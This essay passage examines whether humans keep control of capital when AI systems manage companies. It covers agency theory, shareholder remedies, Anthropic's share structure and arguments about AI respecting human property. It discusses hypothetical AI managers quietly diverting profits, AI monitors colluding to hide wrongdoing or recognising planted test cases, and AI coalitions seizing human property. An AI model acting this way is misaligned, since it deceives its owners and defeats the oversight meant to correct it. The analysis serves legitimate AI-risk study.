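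A more direct approach is to limit what AI systems may own. The reader who questioned Salib suggested giving rights to the first highly capable systems but not to an unlimited number of successors. The reader would also cap their wealth and stop them from using subordinate agents to get around the limit. The last condition is essential because a system allowed to own $1 billion could otherwise control $1 trillion by making a thousand copies of itself. To enforce it, regulators would have to know which systems share the same goals, which is the identification problem that A-corps are supposed to solve. A cap would also give a successful system a reason to hide its gains, though the human share would be safe if the system spent them instead.

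Millidge would stop the process much earlier, by preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially from emerging. Only people would pursue long-term goals. They could still use AI agents to organise an event or automate a business process, as long as the agents followed human instructions and had no lasting aims of their own. Millidge thinks little would be lost, since companies have more use for controllable tools than for independent agents, and suggests that regulators could require human oversight or systems that people can audit.

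One of Millidge's readers doubted this, because an employee who can work coherently towards a distant goal is more valuable than one who cannot, so companies would have a strong incentive to build agents with that ability. Such an agent need not have goals of its own, but its owners may struggle to tell whether it does. Even a successful ban would not eliminate rents, since an agent with no legal property can still divert resources while it works for a human owner.

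Millidge does not expect people to be able to prevent self-supporting AI systems forever. Researchers, criminals or economic pressure will probably produce some eventually, and any that can copy themselves will tend to spread. Millidge hopes that AI systems loyal to people can keep these systems from gathering much power until humans can merge with their machines and compete as equals.

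## Whether shareholders can control managers more capable than they are

Premise 5 is that owning capital gives control over its use. Human companies offer some evidence about this premise, because shareholders already depend on managers who know far more about the business than they do. AI managers would add two difficulties. They could be more capable than the owners as well as better informed, and the accountants and lawyers who help the owners might be AI systems too.

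### Owning a company without running it

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the combined wealth, because no group of shareholders owned enough stock to direct them. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held less than 1% of it. Later researchers disputed the count, but the separation of ownership from control is now familiar.

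The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the costs of this separation in 1976. A manager who owns a whole company bears the full cost of a $1 million private jet. After selling 95% of the shares, the manager still enjoys the jet but bears only $50,000 of the cost. Owners can pay to watch the manager (monitoring), and the manager can pay to reassure them, for example with an outside audit (bonding). Some decisions will still go against the owners' interests, and the resulting cost to owners is called the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Owners should stop increasing monitoring when spending another dollar on it would save them less than a dollar, so even sensible owners tolerate some waste.

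In papers from 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that ownership gives residual control rights, meaning the right to decide how to use an asset in every situation that the contracts leave open. For example, if a contract with the operator of a data centre fixes prices and opening hours but doesn't cover what happens if a new chip makes half the machines worthless, the owner decides. This is the best theoretical support for premise 5, because a fast-changing AI economy would keep producing situations that no contract covered.

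But the right to decide gives little control to someone who cannot judge which option is better. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over decisions. In their model, a boss who knows too little about a question accepts the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, provided their interests are similar enough.

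### What a shareholder can do

In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors manage the business and appoint the executives, so shareholders cannot order a company to close a factory. Shareholders have five main ways to put pressure on directors.

| Remedy | Information it requires | Other owners | Court | Someone to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a proposal | Whether the proposal is good | Usually a majority of votes | Only if someone disputes the result | The managers, who may oppose it |
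| Replace directors | Whether other directors would do better | Usually a majority of votes | Only if the old board resists | New directors who can take over the company's systems |
| Sue | Specific evidence of wrongdoing | None | A judge who can follow the evidence | Officials who can find and move the assets |
| Sell | Something the market does not know yet | None, but there must be a buyer | None | A broker |
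| Dissolve the company | Whether owners would be better off without it | The board and a majority of shares, or every voting shareholder | Sometimes | A liquidator who can take possession of the assets |

The table makes some of these look easier than they are. Many shareholder proposals only advise the board, which can ignore them. A shareholder who thinks managers have harmed the company usually has to sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. If the suit recovers $100 million, a shareholder with 0.01% of the shares gains $10,000. American judges generally defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so showing that the decision was terrible is usually not enough to win.

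Shareholders can easily sell their shares, but selling leaves the managers in place. It disciplines managers only if the share price falls far enough for someone to buy control and replace them. Dissolving the company is the most drastic remedy, but directors can usually block it unless all the voting shareholders agree.

### A company with AI managers, auditors and lawyers

Suppose a company owns $100 billion of data centres and reports profits of $20 billion a year. AI systems manage it, audit it and represent it in court. The owners notice that it spends more on electricity than they expected, and they suspect that the managers are overpaying a power supplier by $2 billion a year. They also suspect that other AI systems run the supplier for their own ends.

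The owners ask for an explanation and receive a 40,000-page account of grid congestion and cooling requirements, which would take more than two years to read at 50 pages a day. The auditors confirm that other data centres pay similar prices, but those also have AI managers and may be overpaying the same supplier.

To replace the board, the owners must persuade the holders of most shares, who are relying on the same 40,000 pages. They also need new managers, but every candidate able to run the company is an AI system, and some may be copies of the current managers.

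A lawsuit could force the company to hand over its records, but the judge would need an AI expert to interpret them. If either the owners' lawyers or the judge's expert are competent and loyal, the court may discover the diversion. Otherwise, the judge has to choose between accounts that no human in the courtroom can check.

Even if the owners win, somebody has to take over the bank accounts, software and machines while the old managers are still running them. A difficult handover that destroyed 15% of the company's value would cost $15 billion, or seven and a half years of the suspected diversion. Owners who saw only a 50% chance that they were right would need 15 years to expect to break even. Managers who understood this could keep the diversion too small to justify removing them.

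The owners could still sell at a price that reflected the $20 billion a year they do receive, but selling would gain them nothing if other companies had similar managers. To dissolve the company, they would need a liquidator, who would face the same handover problem.

Human employees can report a company's fraud to the press, a check that a company without human employees lacks. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, while investors and auditors played a smaller part than their official roles suggest.

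### How closely index funds watch companies

Most small investors leave supervision to a fund. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst projected that their share could reach 40% by 2040.

*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) explains why index fund managers have little reason to supervise the companies they invest in. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and better supervision would raise their value by 0.1%, or $1 million. The fund's investors would want it to spend up to $1 million on supervision. But the fund manager receives only an annual fee of 0.1% of assets, so its income would rise by $1,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate,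 this extra income is worth $10,000 today, and the manager has no reason to spend more than that.

The incentive looks even weaker when compared with the company's total gain. If the fund owns a tenth of the company, supervision that makes the company $10 million more valuable earns the fund manager only $10,000. The fees in the example are realistic, since average fees and expenses at the three firms ranged from 0.09% to 0.30%.

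Other scholars reply that the three managers' holdings are large enough to justify supervision even at these fees. In 2019 the three had more than 1,000 stakes worth at least $1 billion each. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the managers' spending on supervision may be significant but argue that it falls well short of what investors would want. They found that the three devoted limited staff time to most companies and communicated privately with only a small minority. Activist hedge funds, which try to change how particular companies operate, have much better incentives to supervise, but Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) do not consider them a complete solution.

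This is weaker evidence against premise 5 than it seems, because a review by AI may cost much less than one by people. If a review that costs $1 million today cost $5,000, the fund manager in the example would pay for it. It is more worrying as evidence about savers, who have kept buying index funds without much concern about who supervises the companies.

### What votes are worth

Studies consistently find that investors pay more on average for a share with votes than for an otherwise identical share without them, which suggests that votes have some use. But many studies also find that the voting shares sell for less at some companies. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) explains how both results can arise and why the price difference is a poor measure of control.

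In their model, a large shareholder buys shares from small shareholders before a vote. The voting premium measures what one more vote is worth to that shareholder, after allowing for how the purchase affects the share price. Once the large shareholder has enough votes to decide the result, another vote is worth nothing, even though control of the company may be worth billions. If voting premiums disappeared in an AI economy, it could mean that managers no longer listened to shareholders, or that large shareholders already had all the votes they needed.

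Dual-class companies provide more direct evidence. They sell shares with few or no votes to the public, while founders or other insiders keep shares with many votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) finds that about 10% of American companies that went public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has about 42% of the equity but more than 80% of the votes.

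Outside shareholders in dual-class companies have income without control, which is what people would have if only premise 5 failed. Some studies suggest that this costs them money. Masulis, Wang and Xie examined 503 such companies between 1995 and 2003, in which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the claim on profits. Where insiders' votes were larger relative to their claim on profits, chief executives were paid more and investors valued the company's cash less.

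Other results are more favourable. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Investors valued the dual-class companies about 14% more highly relative to their assets in the year of listing, but less highly from the seventh year. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, found in 52 years of American data that valuations rose after companies adopted dual-class shares and then declined, while innovation stayed higher. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on value inconclusive and find no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies keep their jobs longer.

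Shareholders can therefore do well for years without control. But this may depend on what the insiders own. An insider with 39% of the claim on profits loses 39 cents for every dollar that leaves the company. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the claim on profits, the only result in their influential study that held up under every method. AI managers that owned nothing would lack this reason for restraint. Owners could give them shares, but that would weaken premise 4.

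Small shareholders might also give up control for very little money. Burkart and Lee describe a takeover in which a bidder offers to exchange each voting share for a non-voting one. The shareholders accept because they keep all their income and none of them expects their own votes to matter. If a company had a billion shares worth $100 each and the bidder added one cent per share to encourage acceptance, control of a $100 billion company would cost $10 million. An AI system cannot own shares today, but a company it managed could make such an offer. Since 1994, American stock exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, but they allow companies to list with unequal votes from the start.

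### What buyers of Anthropic shares can decide

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a current example of owning part of an AI company without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who decides what:

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others, including the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
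| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no four agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

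Investors still bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. A lawsuit would give the buyers little more influence than a vote, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people it affects, so they could lawfully accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

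Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the co-founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough co-founders had left, because the Class F share disappears if their number stays below three for 90 days.

All these people are human, so the arrangement does not reduce humanity's control and may help to preserve it. Seven people who know the technology and work at the company can probably supervise AI systems better than millions of savers can, and they can put safety ahead of profit without fearing a shareholder revolt. But an AI system could influence the company by persuading or deceiving only a few people. For the other shareholders, premise 5 is already false in this case.

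### Whether control would go before ownership

Millidge argues that people would lose practical control of AI companies well before they lost ownership, and that the loss might become irreversible while humans still owned nearly everything. Managers concentrate on one company, while an index investor owns parts of thousands and hardly thinks about any of them. Outsiders also understand little about how a company works inside. In Millidge's view, owners can usually do no more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would make this harder because they could think faster than people, coordinate better and work in new industries that investors found baffling.

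Shareholders might lose control without noticing. They would still receive dividends, and managers would still follow their instructions whenever the managers already wanted to do the same thing. Shareholders would discover the loss only when they wanted something the managers did not.

The history of human companies supports Millidge's order of events but gives less reason for pessimism about what follows. By Berle and Means's count, managers controlled much of big American business by 1932, yet American shareholders earned 6.7% a year after inflation over the twentieth century. Managers had good reasons to look after shareholders. They needed to raise money, feared takeovers, often owned shares themselves and could go to prison for fraud. AI managers might have none of these reasons if they could finance growth from profits and courts had no effective way to punish them.

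### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Economists who work on agency theory have hardly studied owners who are less capable than their managers. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and asked several contract theorists for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and they found two papers. Economists have written a great deal about owners who know less than their managers, but they usually assume that the owner can reason as well as the manager and knows every action the manager could take.

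An owner who lacks that knowledge can end up paying managers to harm her company. If she offers a bonus for higher profits, for example, she may not know that managers can earn it by weakening the company's protection against cyberattacks. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this situation is easy to model. The harmful result follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it, so the lack of research is not evidence that it won't happen.

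Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, also objected that agency models generally assume that courts enforce contracts, but courts and police may not be able to enforce them against advanced AI systems. Carlier and Davidson replied that enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems help to enforce the contracts. They added that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon realise this and stop using the systems.

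That last step is doubtful when AI managers are much more productive than human ones. Suppose a company earns 5% a year under human managers and 25% under AI managers, who keep 8 percentage points for themselves. The owner receives 17%, so she does better keeping the AI managers than replacing them with humans, even if she knows about the diversion and no court can stop it. She would prefer human managers only if the AI managers took more than 20 points.

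If all companies were in this position, and both sides reinvested everything once a year, the human share of capital would fall from 100% to 50% in about ten and a half years. One owner could not prevent this by refusing to take part. If she earned 5% a year instead of 17%, after 20 years she would have about 11% of the wealth she would otherwise have had. Owners might all be better off if everybody stopped, but each would lose by stopping alone. Carlier and Davidson recognise a similar problem in wartime, when delegating to a dangerous AI system could benefit each side but make humanity worse off.

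Their reply also assumes that owners would notice the failure. Owners would probably notice if an AI manager stopped paying them altogether, but they might never notice a missing 8 points if every company had the same problem.

Competition could limit what managers take, even without courts. If one AI manager pays out 17% and a rival pays out 24%, owners can move their money to the rival, which gives managers who want to keep the capital a reason to pay more. But this works only while owners can take their capital back. Carlier and Davidson doubt that the prospect of future business would restrain AI systems too powerful for police to control, since those systems might have little to gain from dealing with people.

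### Loyal monitors and rival managers

The best defence of premise 5 is that owners would have capable AI systems on their side too. An AI monitor could read all 40,000 pages in the electricity example, check them against weather and grid records, and explain the result in a paragraph. AI lawyers could make a lawsuit worthwhile even for the shareholder who stood to gain only $10,000. AI representatives could study every proposal and vote on behalf of shareholders who now ignore the ballot. Fund managers have already begun to let clients direct the votes on their shares, which Levit and colleagues call pass-through voting.

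Such help could make owners better informed and better organised than they are today. It could also make the threat of dismissal more credible, if a replacement management team had studied the company in advance and could take over within hours.

All this depends on whether the monitors would report managers' wrongdoing to the owners. Suppose managers at one company in ten divert profits, and an honest monitor detects 80% of diversions and never raises a false alarm. After three clean reports from independent monitors, the probability of diversion falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the monitors would cover for managers who were diverting profits. Three clean reports then reduce the probability only to 2.2%, and a thousand more would hardly reduce it further. Owners would do better to choose monitors from different developers, trained in different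 ways, than to hire more copies of the same one.

AI voters have a similar weakness. If assistants built on one model cast 40% of all shareholder votes, that model would have more influence over companies than the three largest index fund managers have now.

Owners can test a monitor's loyalty to some extent, for example by secretly planting 50 fake diversions and seeing whether it reports them. A monitor that missed 6% or more of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 50. But a disloyal monitor that could recognise the planted cases would report all of them and stay silent about the real ones. Checks that people can make themselves, such as whether dividends have reached their bank accounts, are more reliable. However, these checks show whether the owner is receiving an income and reveal little about what the company is doing with the rest of its capital.

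Rival managers can also watch each other. An owner might divide her capital between two AI managers and promise a reward to either one for exposing the other. If each manager diverts $1 billion a year and expects to continue for ten years, the informant could lose up to $10 billion by exposing the other, and the reward has to exceed that loss. With 20 managers, the owner needs only one of them to accept, but no reward would work if they all shared a goal.

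### Setting goals without following the details

With loyal managers and monitors, owners would not need to understand most decisions. Someone who knows no engineering can commission a house and tell whether it has four bedrooms and a dry roof. Owners could similarly ask for cheaper medicines or more housing and judge the results. They would find it much harder to judge a project whose results were 50 years away or whose success only an AI system could measure.

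Unforeseen situations are harder still, and in Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory those are the situations in which the owner decides. Suppose an AI manager considers 10,000 plans and shows the owner three. A loyal manager picks the three she would like best if she understood all 10,000, while a disloyal one picks three that suit its own goals. She chooses either way and may feel equally in control, but her capital is used as she would want only if the manager is loyal.

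Owners must also agree on what they want. Levit and colleagues cite evidence that shareholders differ in their political and environmental views, investment horizons and attitudes to management. In a company with a million owners, profit may be the only goal most of them accept.

A perfectly loyal manager with that goal sells to whoever pays most. If AI systems with their own wealth offer the highest price for computer chips, human-owned factories will make chips for them. The owners could spend the proceeds on other things they want, but the factories' output would serve the AI systems' goals. Owners who wanted the factories to make something else would have to tell the manager and accept a lower return, which would reduce their share of capital over time.

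## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Loyal managers and honest auditors do not help a shareholder if someone can take her shares without consequence. Premise 6 is that AI systems and states honour owners' claims. In a fully automated economy, people could not defend those claims by refusing to work, and might not be able to defend them by force. AI systems would therefore need some reason of their own to leave human property alone.

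### Why AI owners might leave idle people alone

In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hoped that robots would settle disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves. Assadi gives a reason they might want to.

Property rights settle who may use which house or factory, so nobody has to fight over it. They also encourage people to work and invest, because they expect to keep the proceeds. If a powerful group seizes everything a weaker group owns, the remaining owners learn that legal title no longer protects them. They invest less for fear of being next, which leaves less to buy, even for the group that seized the property. An AI system can ignore this damage if it owns nothing, but not if it has savings. Assadi therefore wants AI systems with lasting goals to earn wages and own property, although this would also let them grow rich.

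Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. This argument does not require AI systems to like people, fear them or trade with them. Even an AI whose only goal was to acquire paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and it might get more that way than by joining a risky revolt.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property everywhere.

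Alaska is an easy case, though. A trillion dollars is well under 1% of American wealth, so even a slight loss of trust would outweigh the gain. Alaskans also vote, and many have relatives in other states.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property depends on trade keeping the peace. In their prisoner's dilemma, humans and AI systems get 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

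Salib and Goldstein then add small, enforceable trades that earn each side 3 and can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. Attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so peace also depends on trust. Giving AIs legal rights could help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but no number of trades is enough if the two sides are too impatient. If each side values the next trade 0.1% less than the current one, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 today, and each side does better by attacking. Peace requires a discount below 0.06% per trade. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if they trade daily, which seems achievable,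 but would require extraordinary patience if they trade once a year.

A bigger problem is that people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour becomes worthless, trade in land and other resources will keep the peace only until people have sold those resources. Their hope that people will still find work depends on AI systems being short of chips. If the shortage were instead of energy, which people also need, AI systems would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

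Their argument therefore gives little support to premise 6 under full automation. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even then.

### What happened when governments seized property

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as evidence that seizures ruin economies. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain and tried to eliminate private trade. On AXRP, he says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%.

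Economic historians give similar figures. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Alec Nove puts large-scale industry in 1921 at 21% of its 1913 level, industry as a whole at 31% and agriculture at 60%. The 80% fall is right for large-scale industry but too high for industry as a whole. The population figure is also about right, because Petrograd lost around 70% of its people between 1917 and 1920, and Moscow lost about half.

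It is harder to say how much of this the seizures caused. Russia was also fighting a civil war, had lost much of its foreign trade, and for long periods could not reach its main sources of coal and oil. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income in 2011 and found that most of the collapse came after 1917, which fits both explanations. Output recovered once Lenin allowed private trade again, but by then most of the fighting had ended.

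War Communism is also a poor comparison because the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it. AI systems that took property only from people who did no work would not directly reduce anyone's reward for producing. Seizures from landlords and religious houses are closer comparisons, and some did little visible harm to the wider economy.

Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, a substantial part of the country's total. Lay landowners bought much of it, which gave them a reason to defend the seizure. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found in 2021 that places where monasteries had owned land later industrialised more. Under American occupation after the Second World War, Japan's government forced landlords to sell land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants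 fell from nearly half to about a tenth, and Japan's economy then grew very rapidly for two decades.

Other selective seizures did frighten people who were not targeted. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from someone in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant.

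Owners seem to have stayed calm when they could see who was being targeted and why they themselves were not. This is bad for humans who live off their capital, because people and machines would be very easy to tell apart.

### When seizure would pay

A simple model shows how large the losses from seizing human property would have to be to deter AI systems. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and a united coalition of AI systems owns the rest. Seizing the human share would destroy a fraction d of all wealth through fighting and lost trust. The coalition has 1 − h before the seizure and 1 − d after it, so it gains from seizure when h is greater than d.

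The table assumes that d is 10%. The last column shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile if the coalition would lose everything it owns by failing.

| Human share | AI share before | What the coalition has after seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% of the original total | Never pays |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 11% |

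Assadi's argument implies that people's property would be safe if they held 5% of wealth but not if they held 50%, because AI systems would gain more by seizing the larger share. The argument therefore gives people more reason to expect a comfortable retirement than a large share of control. Assadi may not see this as a defect, since he expects AI systems to end up with most property whatever people do.

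The model also supports his case for AI property. A coalition that owned nothing would have nothing to lose, so any chance of success would make trying to seize human property worthwhile. Letting AI systems own more makes seizure less attractive, but it does so by shrinking the human share that premise 6 is supposed to protect.

The size of d depends partly on how much AI owners value the distant future. Suppose a seizure leaves every surviving owner with a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything. Property is then worth about 9% less to an owner who discounts future income at 5% a year, and a third less to one who discounts it at 1%. Patient AI systems would probably accumulate wealth fastest, but they would also lose the most if a seizure set a precedent.

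A smaller coalition has less reason to hold back, because it keeps everything it seizes but bears only part of the damage. If it owned 20% of all wealth and d were still 10%, seizing a human share of just 2.3% would leave it richer. The other AI owners would suffer some of the damage, so they would have good reason to stop it. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that AI systems might police each other for this reason.

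Both h and d would change over time. While people still run armies and power stations, a seizure could be extremely destructive. Once machines do this work, d might fall quickly, perhaps long before the human share does. In the worked example of unequal saving at a 25% return, humans still own 91% of capital after 46 years. Seizing that share would then be worthwhile unless it caused a catastrophic war.

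People could try to make a takeover less attractive to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources AI systems value if those systems took over. This might deter an attack, but a false alarm could ruin the people it was meant to protect.

### Whether AI systems would expect to be next

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP in February 2026, doubted that fear would spread from human owners to AI owners. AI systems could take property only from owners who produce nothing, so any system that still did useful work would have no reason to fear losing its own.

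Assadi replied that useful systems do not stay useful. He imagined an economy in which weak, medium and strong AI systems all work. Better systems will eventually replace the weak ones, which will then live on their savings just as people do. A system that expects this has reason to oppose any rule that lets workers take property from the idle. Filan found continuing progress plausible but pointed out that designs might eventually reach a physical limit.

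The reply assumes that an obsolete system keeps its own savings and still cares what happens to them. But its developer might upgrade it instead of replacing it, or the system might leave its wealth to a newer one with the same goal. Its property would then always have a productive owner, so a rule against idle owners would not threaten it. On upgrades, Assadi suggested that people might be upgraded too. That could help, but people would then no longer be relying on ownership alone.

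Some AI systems may never become obsolete. Assadi argued that even they might hold back from seizing human property, because weaker systems that saw this happen could go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the strongest systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi suggested that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own computers first. He also expected small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple tasks, so the strongest systems would have to build new ones to replace those they had displaced.

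The last point is fairly persuasive, but it protects the weaker AI systems better than it protects people. If both sides know that small models are indispensable and people are not, the small models have less reason to see an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

Filan's most awkward example was how people treat pigs. By Assadi's reasoning, people should worry that killing weaker creatures sets a bad example for future AI systems, yet most people eat meat. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas every AI system will know that more capable ones are coming. He added that animals do not respect property or life themselves, so they are not part of any mutual arrangement. Both differences are real, but the example still suggests that powerful agents can ignore a distant precedent when that is convenient.

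Even if most AI systems were careful, one might still try to seize human property. Filan considered a case in which each system had a 0.5% chance of trying. With 100 independent systems, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39%. If one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back, because there would be less trust left to protect.

### Whether AI systems could agree to seize human property

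If no AI system can take human property alone, several must agree to take it together, decide how to divide the proceeds, and trust each other not to turn on them afterwards. Assadi expects AI systems to bargain better than people but still face two problems from economic theory. They may hide how strong they are, and they may be unable to commit to keeping their promises.

Some researchers expect AI systems to solve the second problem by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that neural networks are too opaque for this to prove much. AI systems might also build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed AI that enforces an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

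On AXRP, Filan pointed out that AI systems could inspect each other's training data and internal workings much more easily than people can inspect a brain. They might also invent ways of cooperating that people could not understand or join, just as ants cannot join a company. Assadi compared people to an ice-cream seller on a beach who understands very little of how Amazon works. Amazon still leaves the seller alone, and both can use the basic rules of property.

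Comparing AI systems and human owners to Amazon and an ice-cream seller leaves out the police. Amazon has no army, and a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller. Human owners would have similar protection only if someone were able and willing to restrain AI systems on their behalf.

Agreement would be even easier among AI systems that are copies of each other. A million AI agents might be copies of three models, and copies with the same goals would have little to bargain about, so the number of independent goals matters more than the number of systems. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property but oppose letting them reproduce freely, partly because property rights might stop giving them a reason to stay peaceful if they could easily coordinate with their own copies.

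Assadi doubts that AI systems would unite against people simply because they were AI systems. Most divisions between groups do not lead to war, and future conflicts may be between mixed groups of people and machines. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would make a human–machine conflict more likely, and he compares this with slave revolts in which rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

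Under equal rights, the distinction between humans and machines might lose its political importance, but AI owners could still use it to take human property while reassuring each other that their own was safe. A rule that only AI systems may own property would be easy to state and would protect every AI owner equally.

### When Assadi's argument fails

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly overtakes the rest of the world. An AI that could do everything for itself would need neither an economy nor anyone's trust. When he last edited his essay, in January 2026, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5% to 10%.

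That estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If it doubles more than once, progress keeps accelerating. Assadi thought this was about as likely as not for recent AI, but expected a shortage of chips and data to slow progress. The more likely someone thinks rapid acceleration is, the less they should trust property rights.

He also makes an exception for a powerful and sharply separate AI society that suddenly encounters human society. The two would have no shared laws or business ties, so AI owners could take human property without endangering their own arrangements. Gradual development would be safer because AI systems would emerge within human institutions and come to depend on them.

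Assadi told AXRP that he would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. The chance that people lose their property must be higher, since AI systems could take it without killing or enslaving anyone.

### Why sceptics expect property law to fail

Many critics think human property law would not constrain superintelligent AI, and Zvi quotes several of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, compares relying on legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that property has certainly not survived past changes of this size. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mocks the assumption that private property will always remain "sacred and human".

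Yudkowsky's comparison to the sea is too strong for a world with many AI owners. The sea gains nothing from keeping a bargain, but an AI system that owns shares benefits when others respect its ownership. But the sceptics are right that a property system could provide this benefit and still exclude people.

Zvi argues that if people were not losing their wealth fast enough, AI systems might coordinate to take it while still respecting each other's property. In Zvi's view, weak groups that held a large part of a society's wealth have often lost it this way. The seizure model gives the same result when h is greater than d.

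Zvi also endorses Kulveit's argument that as people's share of capital falls towards zero, so does their ability to use or threaten force, and then their control of the state. A legal system could therefore stop protecting people without any revolt, because they would no longer have any influence over it.

Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, is more hopeful and compares humans in an AI economy to American retirees. Most workers would not choose to give a fifth of their pay to 70-year-old strangers, but they pay taxes because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. Patel thinks AI systems would accept a similar burden if it stayed moderate. Those that obeyed human law could lease human-owned factories and power supplies, so they would grow faster than any that left to start again in a desert.

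This argument seems right for the early years, when people own nearly everything that AI systems need. It becomes less convincing once AI systems own their own factories. Retirees also have advantages that human rentiers would lack. They vote, many are parents of taxpayers, and nearly every worker expects to retire.

### Tasmania, the Cherokee and British India

Assadi argues that even conquerors with much better technology have rarely taken everything. The historical record does not divide as neatly as he suggests.

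He thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case where taking everything was rational. In his account, its people had lost most of their technology over thousands of years of isolation and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died.

Historians dispute parts of this account. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that the last groups to resist stopped fighting under a negotiated agreement, which the colony then broke. Survivors petitioned Queen Victoria in 1846, saying they had given up their country freely and had not been prisoners. Lyndall Ryan, in *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012), rejects the idea that Aboriginal Tasmanians died out and follows their history to the present.

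If Reynolds is right, Aboriginal people's ability to negotiate was not enough to protect them. Taking their land did not make settlers distrust each other's titles. The settlers kept a working system of property among themselves and built a profitable wool trade on the land they had taken.

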